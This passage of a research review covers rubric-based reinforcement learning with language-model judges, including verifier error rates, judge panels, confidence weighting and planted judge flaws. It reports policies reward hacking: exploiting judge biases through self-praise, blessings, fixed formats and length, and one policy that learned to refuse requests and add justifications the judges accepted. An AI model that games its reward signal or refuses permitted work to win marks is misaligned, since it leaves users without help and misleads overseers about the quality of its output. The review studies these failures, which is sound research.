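| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member thought the response had met. The true share is probably higher, since the count excludes any criterion that even one panel member thought the response had met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

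Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed that quality suffered with the weak verifier. The policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the last check, when it was 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the policy write responses given the question and the rubric, then measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy is given only the question. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

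They then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36.0%, the response met only part of the criterion, such as naming one of two required symptoms.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the response had only implied or had left out.
- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. This suggests that language models have common weaknesses when they check rubrics, but it doesn't show that they make mistakes on the same responses. Averaging a panel's scores would reduce errors that verifiers make on different responses. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how often the two verifiers were wrong about the same response, and they never trained a policy on the panel.

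A second finding is more discouraging for panels that share a rubric, because the panel's preference reversed without the rubric. With it, the three panel members preferred the medical policy trained with the strong verifier over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

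The rubrics are probably the reason, since about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Every judge that applies such a rubric faithfully neglects the same qualities, so adding judges doesn't correct the problem, but an evaluator that reads the response without the rubric might. These results come from one training run per condition, and the panel may share errors with the verifiers.

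### Which judge errors a policy finds

A judge's flaw affects training only after the policy starts to produce responses that benefit from it. To see when that happens, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known flaws in a judge, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their training reward was

reward = judge's score + α · b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They tried each feature on two data sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases.

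How soon it did so depended on whether the feature occurred in good responses. The measure was an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If a fifth of successful responses and a third of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5.

| Data set and feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
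|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

When a feature tends to accompany good work, training reinforces both together. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so the policy took longer to learn that it earned a bonus. Training on HealthBench with this bonus still lowered the policy's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted flaw raised it to 47.4. A short experiment could easily have ended before the flaw's effect appeared.

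Averaging J judges would divide one judge's bonus by J. Wang, Hao and colleagues didn't test a panel, but they varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. Larger bonuses led to earlier exploitation, but once exploitation had begun, the bonus size hardly affected how fast it spread. The share of high-scoring responses with the format feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every setting. Averaging a flawed judge with sound ones may therefore delay exploitation without preventing it.

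A policy may also rarely or never come across a flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a mathematics judge built to accept any answer written outside the usual box. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited it. A panel has more flaws to find than a single judge, but exploiting each one raises the reward less.

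### Training directly on two judges

In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science questions with rubrics. They took the reward first from each of five language-model judges alone, and then from pairs of judges. They knew of no earlier work that used a panel of judges as the training reward rather than for evaluation, so there is little direct evidence on this approach.

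Besides a plain mean, they tried two refinements. The first gives more weight to a confident judge. A judge marks each response from 1 to 5, and the probabilities it assigns to the five marks give an expected mark E and a variance V. The reward is proportional to

Σ c_j E_j / Σ c_j, where c_j = 1/(1 + V_j)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a mark of 4, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. Their expected marks are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.2, so the combined mark is 3.83, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

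The second refinement drops responses on which the judges disagree by more than a set amount. It gives each such response the average reward of the others in its group, so the response's advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
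| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both refinements | 0.364 |

The plain mean did worse than the better of its two judges. Dropping disagreements, which affected about 5% of responses, made the Gemini and DeepSeek pair slightly better than the best of the five single judges, which scored 0.339. Both refinements together gave the highest score, but GPT-4o-mini was in the winning pair and also graded this benchmark, so the evaluator was not fully held out.

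The science test is a cleaner measure because GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, has an answer key. With the best pair of judges, the average score over five training runs was 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. That difference is less than one question on the half of the test that was used.

Dropping disagreements also can't remove a bias that both judges share, and these judges shared at least one, a preference for longer responses. Liu, Harrington and colleagues list the effect on length for four judges, and training with each one roughly doubled or tripled the average response length. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, a simple length penalty cut responses from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314, on a test that truncated long responses. Correcting a known bias in one judge can evidently improve results about as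 much as adding another judge, at almost no extra expense.

### One stronger judge for the price of a panel

Judging takes up much of the budget in this kind of training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each step may require scoring many long responses against several criteria, so the case for a panel depends on how good its cheaper members are. Landesberg compared two cheap judges with GPT-5.2 at choosing the best of several responses. GPT-5 mini, at a seventh of the price, recovered 52% of the improvement GPT-5.2 would have brought. GPT-4.1 nano, at one thirty-fifth of the price, recovered 2%, which is barely better than choosing at random. Thirty-five copies of GPT-4.1 nano would cost as much as GPT-5.2 but are unlikely to judge as well, because copies repeat each other's errors.

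The evidence is mixed on whether combining judges improves the grading of finished responses. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people more closely than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the majority vote of three models matched experts' labels more closely than single models did.

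A single well-trained evaluator can outperform a panel of judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for the combined language-model judges that helped label its data. The judges scored higher on two of the benchmarks, including one that tests correctness. Running one small reward model also takes far less compute than running the panel, although the human-guided labelling requires work of its own.

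A judge's accuracy on fixed examples is only a rough guide to what happens in training. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a benchmark but trained better policies. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems with judges that didn't see the answer key. The table gives results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters that solved 33% of held-out problems before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column shows how much of its initial ability to reject wrong answers the judge lost during training.

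| Judge | AUC before training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Ability to reject wrong answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 9% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 30% | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 21% | 85% |

Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, better judges lost less of this ability (rank correlation −0.69). Size alone was a poor guide, as the three largest judges differ widely. Even the best judge only prevented harm, leaving the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy at 61%, while rewards from the answer key raised it to 65%.

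Wang didn't test panels, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how large one would need to be. If a judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the smallest judge's AUC of 0.740 puts their averages 0.91 standard deviations apart, and the 7-billion-parameter judge's AUC of 0.885 puts them 1.70 apart. Averaging multiplies the separation by the square root of the effective number of judges, so matching the larger judge would take (1.70/0.91)² ≈ 3.5 independent judges of the smallest size.

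Five of the smallest judges together have about as many parameters as the large one. They would be equivalent to 3.5 independent judges only if their errors had a correlation of 0.11 or lower. At 0.39, the average Kohli measured for nine larger judges, they would be equivalent to about two, with a combined AUC of roughly 0.82. A single 3-billion-parameter judge does better. This estimate favours the stronger judge, but it covers only accuracy before training, not how well a panel resists a policy that learns to exploit its errors.

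Developers can also strengthen a judge by letting it reason before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of different sizes to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the gold evaluator. All the judges without reasoning, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking, though it appeared later with the larger ones. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters kept improving according to the gold evaluator. The reasoning took a lot of computation, and the judges occupied 32 processors, as many as the policy's training.

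The high marks were another form of reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues read one such policy's responses and found that it had learned to refuse requests and add justifications that the judge accepted. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training and compared responses in pairs instead of marking them one at a time. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A panel of GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, would therefore have rewarded the refusals as well.
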